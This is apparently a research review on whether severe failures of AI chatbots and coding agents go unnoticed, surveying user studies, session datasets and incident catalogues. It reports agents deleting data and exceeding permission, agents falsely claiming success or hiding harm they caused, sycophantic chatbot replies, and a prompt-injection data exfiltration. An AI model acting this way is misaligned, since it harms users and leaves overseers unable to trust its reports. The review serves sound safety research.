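Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent produced correct code in two tasks, code with an obvious defect in two, and code with a silent defect in two. The obvious defects made a required check fail, while code with silent defects passed it. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

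Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Most participants tried to check the code, but the main difficulty was knowing what to test. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required check, but what they did was often too general to help, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 cases (49%) and recognised what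 it meant in 30 of those 35 (86%). These are the rates of obtaining and recognising a usable signal in the chain behind detection probability. Participants fixed another two defects by other routes.

Dissanayake and colleagues give no comparable catch rate for the obvious defects. Participants could not move on until the check passed, and a comment told them what had gone wrong, so the procedure pushed them to find the problem. The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of how often people miss this set of silent defects, but not of how much more often they miss them than obvious ones.

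It didn't vary severity either. Catch rates ranged from 75% for the ignored refunds to 8% for a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes. This gap is weak evidence that people take more care over money, because there were only six silent defects, some were probably much harder to find than others, and nobody graded the harm they would do.

Other evidence suggests that perceived stakes affect how carefully people check. One participant said that these tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't need as much effort. In separate interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools, people said that they checked important work more closely. This favours the sceptics, because people who check most closely where a mistake would do serious harm should catch more of the serious mistakes. But people can only respond to the stakes they see, and an agent can do serious damage during a task that looks like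 routine tidying and so gets no extra scrutiny.

Larger pieces of work may be even harder for people to check. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, inserted errors into a research paper that an AI agent had written about its own work, then gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had the paper and the code found one inserted error between them. Another four, who also had the full research log and an "audit agent" that could search it and answer questions, found an average of 3.5 each.

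With eight reviewers, the exact figures mean little, but the large difference suggests that visibility depends heavily on what a reviewer can search, as well as on the error. Queen and colleagues also used the audit agent to find a problem that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded the data reserved for the final test, against the researchers' instructions. That could have invalidated the results, and the evidence was in the logs. The researchers traced the download to a particular round, went back to an earlier version of the project and continued from there with tighter controls.

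This experiment varies the reviewers' access rather than the seriousness of the errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) comes closer in form by testing AI reviewers on scientific papers with inserted errors of four types, including mathematical and citation errors, each at three levels of "severity". But the levels (subtle, clear and blatant) describe how obvious an error is, not how much harm it does. A subtle slip in a proof could overturn a paper's main result, and a blatantly wrong citation might affect nothing. A reader who took "severity" to mean harm would conclude that harmful errors are easy to catch, when the benchmark's "severe" errors are easy to see by design.

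None of these experiments compares how often people catch harmful errors with how often they catch harmless ones.

### Crossing severity with visibility

A better test would plant both mild and severe faults, each in a loud and a quiet version, and assign them at random. Suppose an agent copies prescriptions into patients' records and a person checks each record against the original. Every record lists both a vitamin and a blood thinner, and the researchers multiply one of the two doses by ten. The record system displays a dose warning only in the loud version. The same error would probably do little harm in the vitamin dose but could be fatal in the blood thinner dose.

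Because both drugs appear in every record, the checkers can't tell in advance which records carry the greater risk. They may still look harder at the blood thinner, and the experiment should capture this because it is one way severity could make a fault more visible. Some records should contain no fault, so the researchers can count false alarms. Otherwise, a checker who objected to everything would appear to detect faults perfectly.

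The researchers would need many faults, not just one pair of drugs. Dissanayake and colleagues found catch rates from 8% to 75% among defects they had designed to be equally silent, so with only one fault of each kind, a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of severity. Separate experts would have to grade the potential harm of each fault without knowing whether it would come with a warning. The checkers would also need a reason to care, such as a bonus that shrinks in proportion to the harm they let through, although losing a bonus is still very different from injuring a patient.

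The experiment would have to be fairly large. If people catch 40% of quiet mild faults and 20% of quiet severe ones, a study needs roughly 80 independent observations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 40% and 30%, the study needs about 350 of each. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 observations of silent defects in total.

Suppose people catch 90% of loud faults and 40% of quiet ones, regardless of severity. That would confirm Kraishan's heading, at least for these checkers. If they still caught 40% of the quiet mild faults but only 20% of the quiet severe ones, severe faults would be harder to notice even with the same signals available. If they caught 60% of the quiet severe ones, they would be paying more attention when the stakes were higher, as the sceptics would expect.

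But even a clear result would not settle whether severe failures are less visible in real use. The researchers assign warnings at random to remove any natural link between a fault's severity and its visibility, and that link is a large part of the thesis. Suppose people catch 90% of loud faults and 40% of quiet ones, regardless of severity. If 60% of severe faults in real use are quiet but only 20% of mild ones are, people will catch 60% of the severe faults and 80% of the mild ones. If those shares are reversed, they will catch 80% of the severe faults and 60% of the mild ones. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases, so researchers also need to know how often severe and mild faults are quiet when agents do real work.

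## What users' reactions reveal in recorded sessions

Recorded sessions show people using AI systems for their own purposes, so they could reveal how often severe and mild failures go unmentioned. Researchers can look for failures and then check whether the user reacted. This can find failures that nobody mentioned, but someone other than the user has to decide what counts as a failure. Researchers can also start from users' complaints and work back to what went wrong. A complaint is better evidence that something did go wrong, but this approach misses any failure the user didn't mention.

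### Failures that drew no complaint

Potts and Sudhof started from the failures in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English-language conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit material, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for failures, and it classified 62,557 of the conversations as containing one.

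| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (no overt reaction) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible (the user reacted) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

In a mixed case, for example, the user corrects a factual error but says nothing about a requirement that the chatbot dropped.

Potts and Sudhof used AI annotators because checking one conversation properly can take a lot of research, especially when it involves complex code or several languages. Three models first tagged each conversation for 50 signals in the chatbot's behaviour, such as contradicting itself, and 13 in the user's, such as frustration. Opus then read a short report of these tags, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus and another model, GPT-5.4, agreed in 94% of cases when they worked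 from the reports and 86% when they worked from the conversations.

The higher figure doesn't show that the labels are more accurate, because two annotators who read the same summary will tend to reach the same verdict even if the summary is wrong. The underlying tags were also less consistent than the verdicts. The annotator models' agreement on whether a reply contained a factual error was only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations while developing the categories, but they report no comparison of the final labels with human ones. They argue that the annotators could reliably detect failures because the annotators were far more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models they were judging. That is plausible for factual errors, but less so for judging what a user wanted from a one-line request.

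### What it means when a user leaves

In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to object. Almost any failure there will count as invisible. When only conversations with more than one user message are counted, the invisible share of failures falls from 79% to 50%.

A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that many of the invisible failures, which make up 79% of the total, came from people who asked one question and left. Presumably, nearly all of the 13,189 visible or mixed failures occurred in longer conversations. If they make up half of the failures there, about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures (73%) came from conversations in which the user wrote only once. A smaller sample of single-message conversations had a lower failure rate, which would reduce this share to about half.

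Leaving is hard to interpret even in longer conversations. The most common type of invisible failure was the walkaway, in which the user stops writing although the annotator thinks their goal is unresolved. For this type, annotators were told that "the absence of a signal IS the signal". But people also stop writing when they have what they need. Someone who asks for ten café names might like the fourth and close the window, and an annotator who finds the list too generic could record this as a failure followed by a walkaway. A second user might spot a wrong answer and look up the right one elsewhere, while a third believes the wrong answer and acts on it. The log shows the same silence in all three cases, but only the third user has been harmed without knowing it.

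Some of the problem tags also describe behaviour that many users wouldn't mind. In a sample of 2,000 single-message conversations, the annotators tagged 39.5% of the original replies for going ahead without asking a clarifying question and 17.2% for delivering more than the user had asked for. These tags don't automatically make a conversation a failure, but Opus relied on tags like them to classify conversations as failures or not.

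Potts and Sudhof didn't rate the severity of failures. The appendices define every type of failure and list all 63 signals, but none of these types or signals measures how much harm a failure did or could have done. A fabricated drug dose and a poem in the wrong style would each count as one failure. The results therefore support the claim that most chatbot failures draw no complaint, at least in brief conversations, but they don't show whether severe failures draw fewer complaints than mild ones.

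Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users often have expertise and can run the code to see whether it works. This fits the idea that people complain about what they can check. However, Potts and Sudhof warn that the statistic behind this finding can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts between subjects were weaker when they used simple proportions.

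The chatbots in WildChat are now old, so Potts and Sudhof gave the 2,000 single messages to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and annotated the new replies in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is informative even though Opus was grading some of its own answers. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that isn't informative, because no user read the new replies and could complain about them, so nearly every failure was bound to count as invisible. Potts and Sudhof had chosen single messages because they didn't trust simulated users to respond realistically.

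### Failures that developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from complaints and studied agents instead of chatbots. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used the agents either inside a code editor or on the command line, where people tend to delegate larger tasks.

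GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer corrected it or objected. A second pass removed episodes that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled the damage each episode caused.

| Damage | Share of episodes |
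|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
| Effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage to the system, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to the system, hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not observable | 0.91% |

In a typical case from the largest group, a developer asked whether a web page could be split into numbered pages. The agent added endless scrolling instead, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

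Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent that was supposed to help set up passwordless login repeatedly changed the configuration of the service that stored user accounts. According to the developer, the changes had destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next plan would have deleted the accounts again. Other agents finalised a release without permission, or rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Five of the 11 episodes affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with about 3% of the 1,361 episodes with easily reversed damage.

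Complaints about coding agents are overwhelmingly about wasted time and lost trust. We would expect this pattern if users catch mainly shallow failures, but also if agents rarely do serious damage.

### Why the damage figures fit both views

The 11 severe episodes could be nearly all the severe failures in these sessions or a small fraction of them. There were about 12 such failures if developers objected to 90% of them, and about 550 if they objected to 2%. We can't tell which estimate is closer from the share of severe episodes among complaints, as the earlier comparison of two agents with the same record showed.

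The damage scale also measures the harm that occurred, so some of the 90.50% may be near misses that could have been severe. Tang and colleagues similarly warn against reading the low damage as evidence that agents are safe, because developers often deal with the consequences of a failure themselves before it spreads.

To support this, they report that 91.49% of the fixes shown in sessions followed a developer's objection, though only 9.33% of episodes showed a fix. The 91.49% figure overstates how much fixes depend on the developer, because an episode was collected only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected. This excluded most errors that agents spotted and repaired themselves.

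The sessions are also short, with a median of three developer messages in an editor or five on the command line. The method usually picks up a failure only if the developer recognises it before the session ends, which excludes failures with a long silence period. An agent might leave a security hole that an attacker finds six months later. The complaint would then go to a security team or a lawyer, and the session in which the agent wrote the code would still look successful.

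The severity labels are uncertain. Two researchers labelled 100 episodes, settled their disagreements and compared the result with GPT-5.4's labels. The model's severity labels matched theirs 64% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the six things it labelled. Before settling their disagreements, the researchers had agreed on severity in only 71% of cases, so the distinctions are hard for people as well. A random sample of 100 episodes would contain on average 0.07 of the hard-to-reverse kind, so this check could hardly test how well the model recognises them. If one in every 1,000 episodes labelled as effort or trust only had done lasting damage, correcting those labels would add about 15 severe episodes and more than double the total.

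Tang and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. So it is reasonable to conclude that such damage is rare among complaints, but not to rely on the 0.07% figure, because a rate nearly 30 times as high would also fall below 2%.

The problems so far mostly suggest that the figures could miss severe failures, but another affects mild ones and weakens the case for the thesis. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers often work around small coding errors without mentioning them. A developer who sees a misspelled variable name will probably just correct it in the editor. Such failures don't appear in the conversation, although the developer noticed them immediately and they did almost no harm. Tang and colleagues expect a more complete record of agents breaking explicit rules or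 doing things nobody asked for, because people tend to object. If enough trivial errors are missing, severe failures could make up an even smaller share of all failures than of complaints.

The episodes rejected from the collection hint at how many failures go unremarked. The second pass rejected 13,778 candidate episodes. In about 39% of these (more than 5,000), GPT-5.4 had flagged the agent's behavior as wrong but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Tang and colleagues had good reason to discard these cases, because the model was often applying its own standard for how an agent should behave. But the same filter would also remove real failures that the developer had overlooked. Experts could examine a sample of these cases along with the code to estimate how many were real failures and how serious they were.

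Developers on the command line complained less often than those in editors (0.051 versus 0.132 episodes per message). Yet when their agents did damage, 39% of it reached beyond the immediate task into the rest of the project or an outside system, compared with 14% in editors. This fits the thesis, and could mean that people miss more failures when they delegate more, while the agent has more opportunity to do harm. However, the groups used different agents for different tasks, and most of the command-line sessions were more recent, so better agents could also explain the lower rate of complaints.

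### False reports of success

In 22.58% of the episodes, an agent gave a false account of its own work. One developer asked an agent to check, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten items were done. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the program failed because the database lacked the necessary column.

False reports matter for visibility because developers may rely on them to decide what to check. Their share of episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per message fell, so false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. The growth in their share was statistically clear in the combined data, but not in editor or command-line sessions alone. False reports were more common on the command line, so part of the rise may come from the growing number of command-line sessions in the data.

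These are also only the false reports that developers caught. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce didn't rely on complaints. It used AI judges to read 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. This method could find lies that users believed, but the rate doesn't measure the resulting damage. To learn whether people catch the most harmful lies less often, researchers would also have to record how each user responded and what the lie concealed.

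### Vulnerable code that developers accepted

Many of Transluce's transcripts came from the public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The collection was first released in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 projects. Tang and colleagues also took 5,785 of their sessions from the April release, so the sources overlap.

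SWE-chat links each conversation to the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history), so Baumann and colleagues can measure some failures without relying on users' complaints. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known patterns of weakness, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new weaknesses. They call sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code "vibe coding".

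| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Fixed vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at almost four times the rate of commits that contained only human-written code. But users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, pushed back after roughly 46% of messages whether or not they were vibe coding. This is only weak evidence that developers didn't notice the extra vulnerabilities. If they had noticed and objected, pushback might have been higher in vibe coding sessions, but security is one of many things people object to, so a few more security complaints would barely change the overall rate.

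Baumann and colleagues do not report whether users objected to particular vulnerabilities. All the flaws they counted had reached a commit, so any objections did not keep them out of the project. Some developers may have known about a weakness and accepted it. In a third of the findings, an automated build step refers to outside code by a label that can later point to different code. This could let an attacker in, but it does no harm unless somebody exploits it. The counts also don't distinguish critical flaws from minor ones.

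Researchers could run a better test on the same data. Security experts could grade each flaw's potential harm without seeing the conversation, and other reviewers could check whether the developer had objected to the lines containing it. The test would also have to include flaws that an agent wrote but that never reached a commit, since developers may have caught some of those. It would cover only flaws that Semgrep can recognise, but it would compare severity and visibility for the same failures during real work.

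Rates of pushback are currently a poor guide to rates of failure. Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 46% of messages, while Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 20 messages on the command line, even though the two studies shared some sessions. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Baumann and colleagues included changes of direction, so a developer who has a better idea halfway through a task may count as pushing back although the agent did nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues treated several complaints about one problem as a single episode and required quotations to support it. The model that labelled pushback for SWE-chat also made mistakes, matching human judgements about whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

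SWE-chat shows developers stopping agents early. Claude Code can present a plan and ask to leave its planning mode before it edits any code. This step made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many users evidently read the plan and stopped the agent from carrying it out.

SWE-chat is missing some failures that users noticed, because it leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent produced and so made no commit. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could affect the average success score, which was 73.2 out of 100 when a model rated the sessions. If 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. These abandoned sessions are likely to include some of the most obvious failures, so the collection can understate conspicuous failures as well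 as hidden ones.

### When users approve of harmful advice

A thumbs-up shows that the user was pleased, while silence may mean many things. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that people can be especially pleased with conversations that could harm them. The study analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

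The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or with a habit of letting the chatbot make personal decisions for them. They call this disempowerment potential. They measured potential because a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or what they do afterwards. A smaller model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining one from "none" to "severe" on all three dimensions.

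The potential to distort a user's beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against the user. It endorsed what the user already believed more often than it invented facts. In other conversations, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

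Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. On all three dimensions, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A model, not the user, graded the potential harm, so the severity grade did not depend on how long the problem went unnoticed. This makes the finding more relevant to the thesis than a count of unremarked failures. It suggests that user dissatisfaction is a poor guide to where this kind of harm occurs.

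In one group of about 50 cases, Claude drafted or coached messages that users sent to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many immediately regretted it, saying the message hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own judgement. Some had damaged the relationship. In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality, and appeared to act on them by ending relationships, sending hostile messages or preparing public announcements. Most kept believing these accounts and expressed no regret.

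Someone who sends an unwelcome message gets a reply showing that something has gone wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may treat every objection as further proof, so the harm can grow without ever prompting a complaint. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people can regret something without going back to tell the chatbot.

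The ratings have several weaknesses as a test of the thesis. People who give feedback may differ from those who don't. Disempowerment potential also appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. If people generally give higher ratings to conversations about their personal lives, an overall comparison would make the risky conversations look more popular than they are. The comparison also combines moderate and severe cases, so it doesn't show whether approval keeps rising as the potential harm gets worse.

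The grades are also approximate. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation Opus rated moderate might be one a person would call mild.

How far this applies to agents depends on what the user can see when they give the rating. A chatbot does this kind of harm by changing what a person thinks or does, and it can impair the judgement the person needs to notice the harm. An agent can also do harm directly, and the results often contradict any favourable account it gives. The developer who lost the user accounts could tell something was wrong without reflecting on their values, and swore repeatedly when saying so.

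But people often rate an agent's work as soon as it is finished, when they have seen only a working demonstration and a confident report. A developer might well give a thumbs-up to code with an undetected security hole. Only the user can rate the work, so the partner whom Claude called toxic could not give a rating, and neither would the customers whose data the insecure code exposed be able to.

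Approval can also influence how later systems behave, because companies use human preferences to train them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and is used to reward systems during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Rewarding agents for approval given at the end of a task could likewise encourage them to hide or play down problems. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't determine why, and the mix of people who gave feedback may have changed.

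An operator could get a more useful rating by asking the user again a month later, once they have had time to run the code or hear back from the person they wrote to. This would pick up some of the regret that an immediate rating misses. It wouldn't help with users who still believe something false, or with harm to people nobody asks.

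## Collections of incident reports

A recorded session usually ends before an attacker finds the security hole or a customer notices the wrong bill. Incident reports describe harm that somebody has already traced to an AI system, so they are the obvious place to look for severe failures. They also contain the best evidence that some disasters are hard to miss.

### Deletions and who noticed them

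The best-known example is the Replit deletion, in which an agent deleted data after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion in a public reply that began by mentioning the user's post, which suggests that the company learned of it from the user rather than from an alarm. The agent also claimed that the loss was final, which could have delayed recovery by discouraging attempts to restore the data.

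*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a project that collects reports of harm by agents and rebuilds the incidents to test what caused them. Three of its cases from 2026 resemble the Replit case.

| Agent | What it destroyed | Whose loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | A live database, during a code freeze | The user's company |
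| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | The live servers and database of DataTalks.Club | The user's organisation |
| Claude Cowork, while tidying a desktop | A folder with all the photos from a camera | The user's wife |
| An assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent | More than 200 emails | The user, a safety director at Meta |

The OpenClaw assistant was told only to suggest deletions. It lost that instruction when it condensed its earlier conversation to save space, and then began deleting.

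In all four cases, the user or someone close to them suffered the loss and was likely to notice it. The cases support the sceptics on one kind of severe failure, the sudden loss of something the user cares about. They provide little evidence about harm to strangers.

Collections of incident reports are also weaker evidence of how quickly failures are noticed, and how severe they are, than they first appear. ROGUE-AI has no label for how long a loss went unnoticed or whether anyone reversed it, and press reports can give different figures for the same loss. When an agent mistakenly sent a large amount of one cryptocurrency instead of a small sum in another, the transfer was valued at $250,000 in one headline and $442,000 in another.

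Some deletions are hard to notice. A user reported that Cowork had destroyed documents while reorganising them. Apple's iCloud had moved the contents online and left empty placeholders on the computer, and the agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. In a reconstruction of the incident, the placeholders passed the user's own check that the copies were correct, so an owner might not discover the loss until they opened a file. Two commercial coding agents made the same mistake in all six of their test sessions.

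A disaster that is obvious afterwards can also be hard to see coming. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent has to fix a small bug, and the tests it would normally run share a database with the live site. The control is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested five recent models, and the agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. They also had a model read 164 harmful sessions from various incidents. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard but never named it before acting.

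The agents often didn't warn the user afterwards either. A program checked the final state of each simulated system, so the researchers knew when harm had occurred regardless of what the agent reported. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). Nobody graded the severity of the harm, so the counts can't show whether agents are less candid about worse damage. But a user who relies on the final message will miss many failures that are plain from the files.

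### Silent failures in one assistant

Wu's study covers failures that raised no usable alarm. The assistant runs on a single Mac, performs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator reported that all was well. One began with a single malformed character:

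1. A nightly job was reading about 290 notes and asking a language model to pick out interesting signals. The malformed character, in text taken from the web, cut one of its requests short.
2. The program that received the request rejected it and returned an error.
3. The job printed the error in the same place as its results, so the next program stored the error message as if it were a finding.
4. A second request asked a model to find themes across the findings. The model turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although the company, which hosts AI models, had no such crisis.
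5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

Every program in this chain worked as designed, and every test passed. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel. The owner could see the false analysis all along but had no obvious reason to think it was false.

Wu reports that a person found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis. Wu now spends half an hour a week deliberately looking for such oddities. Most of these failures were therefore silent but still visible to the user. The 70% is a rough estimate, since Wu calls the shares "qualitative" and lists other detection channels only as "high" or "rising". It may also reflect an unusually attentive owner.

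The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks, but they mostly covered problems that someone had already thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would wholly or largely block 13 of the 15 from recurring. For months, 67 checks tested nothing because they ran an empty piece of code, yet they reported success.

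According to Wu, the silence periods ranged from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file whose name happened to have a special meaning in the system. This made the model answer every message with a code word, which another component removed, so the owner received nothing. An owner who gets no replies has a fairly good clue that something is wrong, even if every indicator is green.

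The 60-day case was a failing backup to an external disk. The Mac's privacy controls had denied the backup job access to the disk. They also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu also calls the same 60 days an investigation, during which six explanations failed over several weeks. Somebody must therefore have known that the backup was broken, though not why, well before the 60 days were up, so the silence period as this report defines it was shorter. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage, so the shortest silence period may be less than 13 hours.

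Wu calls invented output like the platform crisis the most dangerous class of failure but doesn't rate the severity of any incident. Most of the harm described seems modest, such as a false news item or a day without replies. The broken backup would have done almost no harm if the main disk kept working, but a great deal if that disk had failed and held the only copy of something important. Wu found that failures lasted longest where nothing was checking for them, for example in the gap between a program and the operating system's permissions. But a minor failure could go unnoticed there as easily as a serious one.

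The study also can't show what share of the assistant's failures were silent. Wu treated obvious crashes as routine maintenance and didn't write them up, and the study couldn't include failures that nobody had discovered by June, which may have stayed silent the longest.

### Severity and silence in the same collection

Bajaj rated the severity and detectability of 36 public incidents, so the collection could in principle be used to test whether severe failures are less visible. The share of incidents rated critical or high severity is 81% in the summary table but 83% in the text, a difference of one incident.

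Bajaj has released the labels but doesn't report how many incidents were both severe and silent. The paper does break both ratings down by type of failure, but some of the severity figures can't be right. For example, it rates 71% of four infrastructure incidents as critical or high, which no whole number of incidents can produce. The figure fits five out of seven, which is what Bajaj would get by including three invented incidents that the paper elsewhere leaves out of its statistics. Two other types have the same problem. Subtracting the sound figures from the total gives this breakdown:

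| Type of failure | Public incidents | Critical or high | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, integration and model drift | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 29 | 19 |

Evaluation failures were the type most often silent and least often severe. But Bajaj defines them as breakdowns in the tests and monitoring that should detect problems, and describes them as silent by definition. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent.

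These totals put limits on how severity and silence can overlap. All five evaluation failures were silent, for instance, so the two that were less severe must have been silent as well. Working through the other rows in the same way gives two extremes:

| | Silent among the 29 severe incidents | Silent among the 7 less severe incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents as visible as possible | 12 (41%) | 7 (100%) |
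| Severe incidents as hidden as possible | 17 (59%) | 2 (29%) |

The severe incidents could therefore have been much easier or much harder to detect than the others. At least 12 of them raised no alarm, so monitoring can miss severe incidents, but this doesn't show that they are harder to detect than minor ones.

Bajaj assigned the ratings alone. A second person classified 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj about the type of failure every time, but that check didn't cover severity or detectability.

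Many of the cases aren't about agents either. They include a lawyer who filed court citations that ChatGPT had invented, and an Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist. In both cases a person, not the AI, acted on the text. The collection also includes a ChatGPT outage, the Post Office's Horizon accounts and slow responses from Amazon's Alexa. The share of cases that were silent is therefore not an estimate for AI agents.

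### How a case gets into a catalogue

Two larger catalogues focus on agents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it that supported the claim. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

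The registry doesn't grade severity. It records only whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, which was true of 184 records (38%). That share depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
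| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Researchers who publish many demonstrations can lower the share of recorded incidents that involve harm without making any agent safer. In the 336 records where a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm. Without the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share is 40%. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating these figures as failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

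A record can cover one lost folder or an attack with thousands of victims. Kumar and colleagues couldn't analyse reversibility or financial loss because the sources contained too little information about either, so the catalogue can't separate minor losses from ruinous ones.

The harm label also depends on somebody noticing the harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it. The registry reasonably lists this as a demonstration, because nobody had documented harm to a customer. But the record would look the same if an attacker had used the weakness to copy a company's files unnoticed. The registry can therefore list a severe hidden failure as harmless, which can't happen with a failure as obvious as a deleted database.

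ROGUE-AI started with 253 reports found through web searches. AI agents did most of the work. An agent compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. It confirmed 168 reports as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two contradicted their sources, leaving 244 verified incidents.

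One of the two concerned a Swedish television show. According to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error. The story was newsworthy because months of work were lost and an AI agent was supposedly responsible. Without the check, it would have counted as another highly visible failure caused by an agent.

Checking reports can remove incidents that a headline wrongly blamed on an agent, but it can't uncover those that an agent caused and people blamed on a colleague, because the search only finds reports that mention an agent. The cause of other incidents is disputed. Press reports said that Amazon's Kiro agent caused the outage in China by deciding to delete and recreate part of the service, while Amazon blames badly configured access controls. In such cases an agent may well have taken the action while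 a person made it possible, and whoever compiles the catalogue has to choose which to record as the cause.

ROGUE-AI's verified incidents include 72 that caused harm in real use and qualified for rebuilding. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, while agents disclosed data in 10. In 76 of the demonstrations by researchers, an attacker hid instructions in something the agent read, and 44 of those attacks disclosed data. Only two of the 72 real incidents involved hidden instructions.

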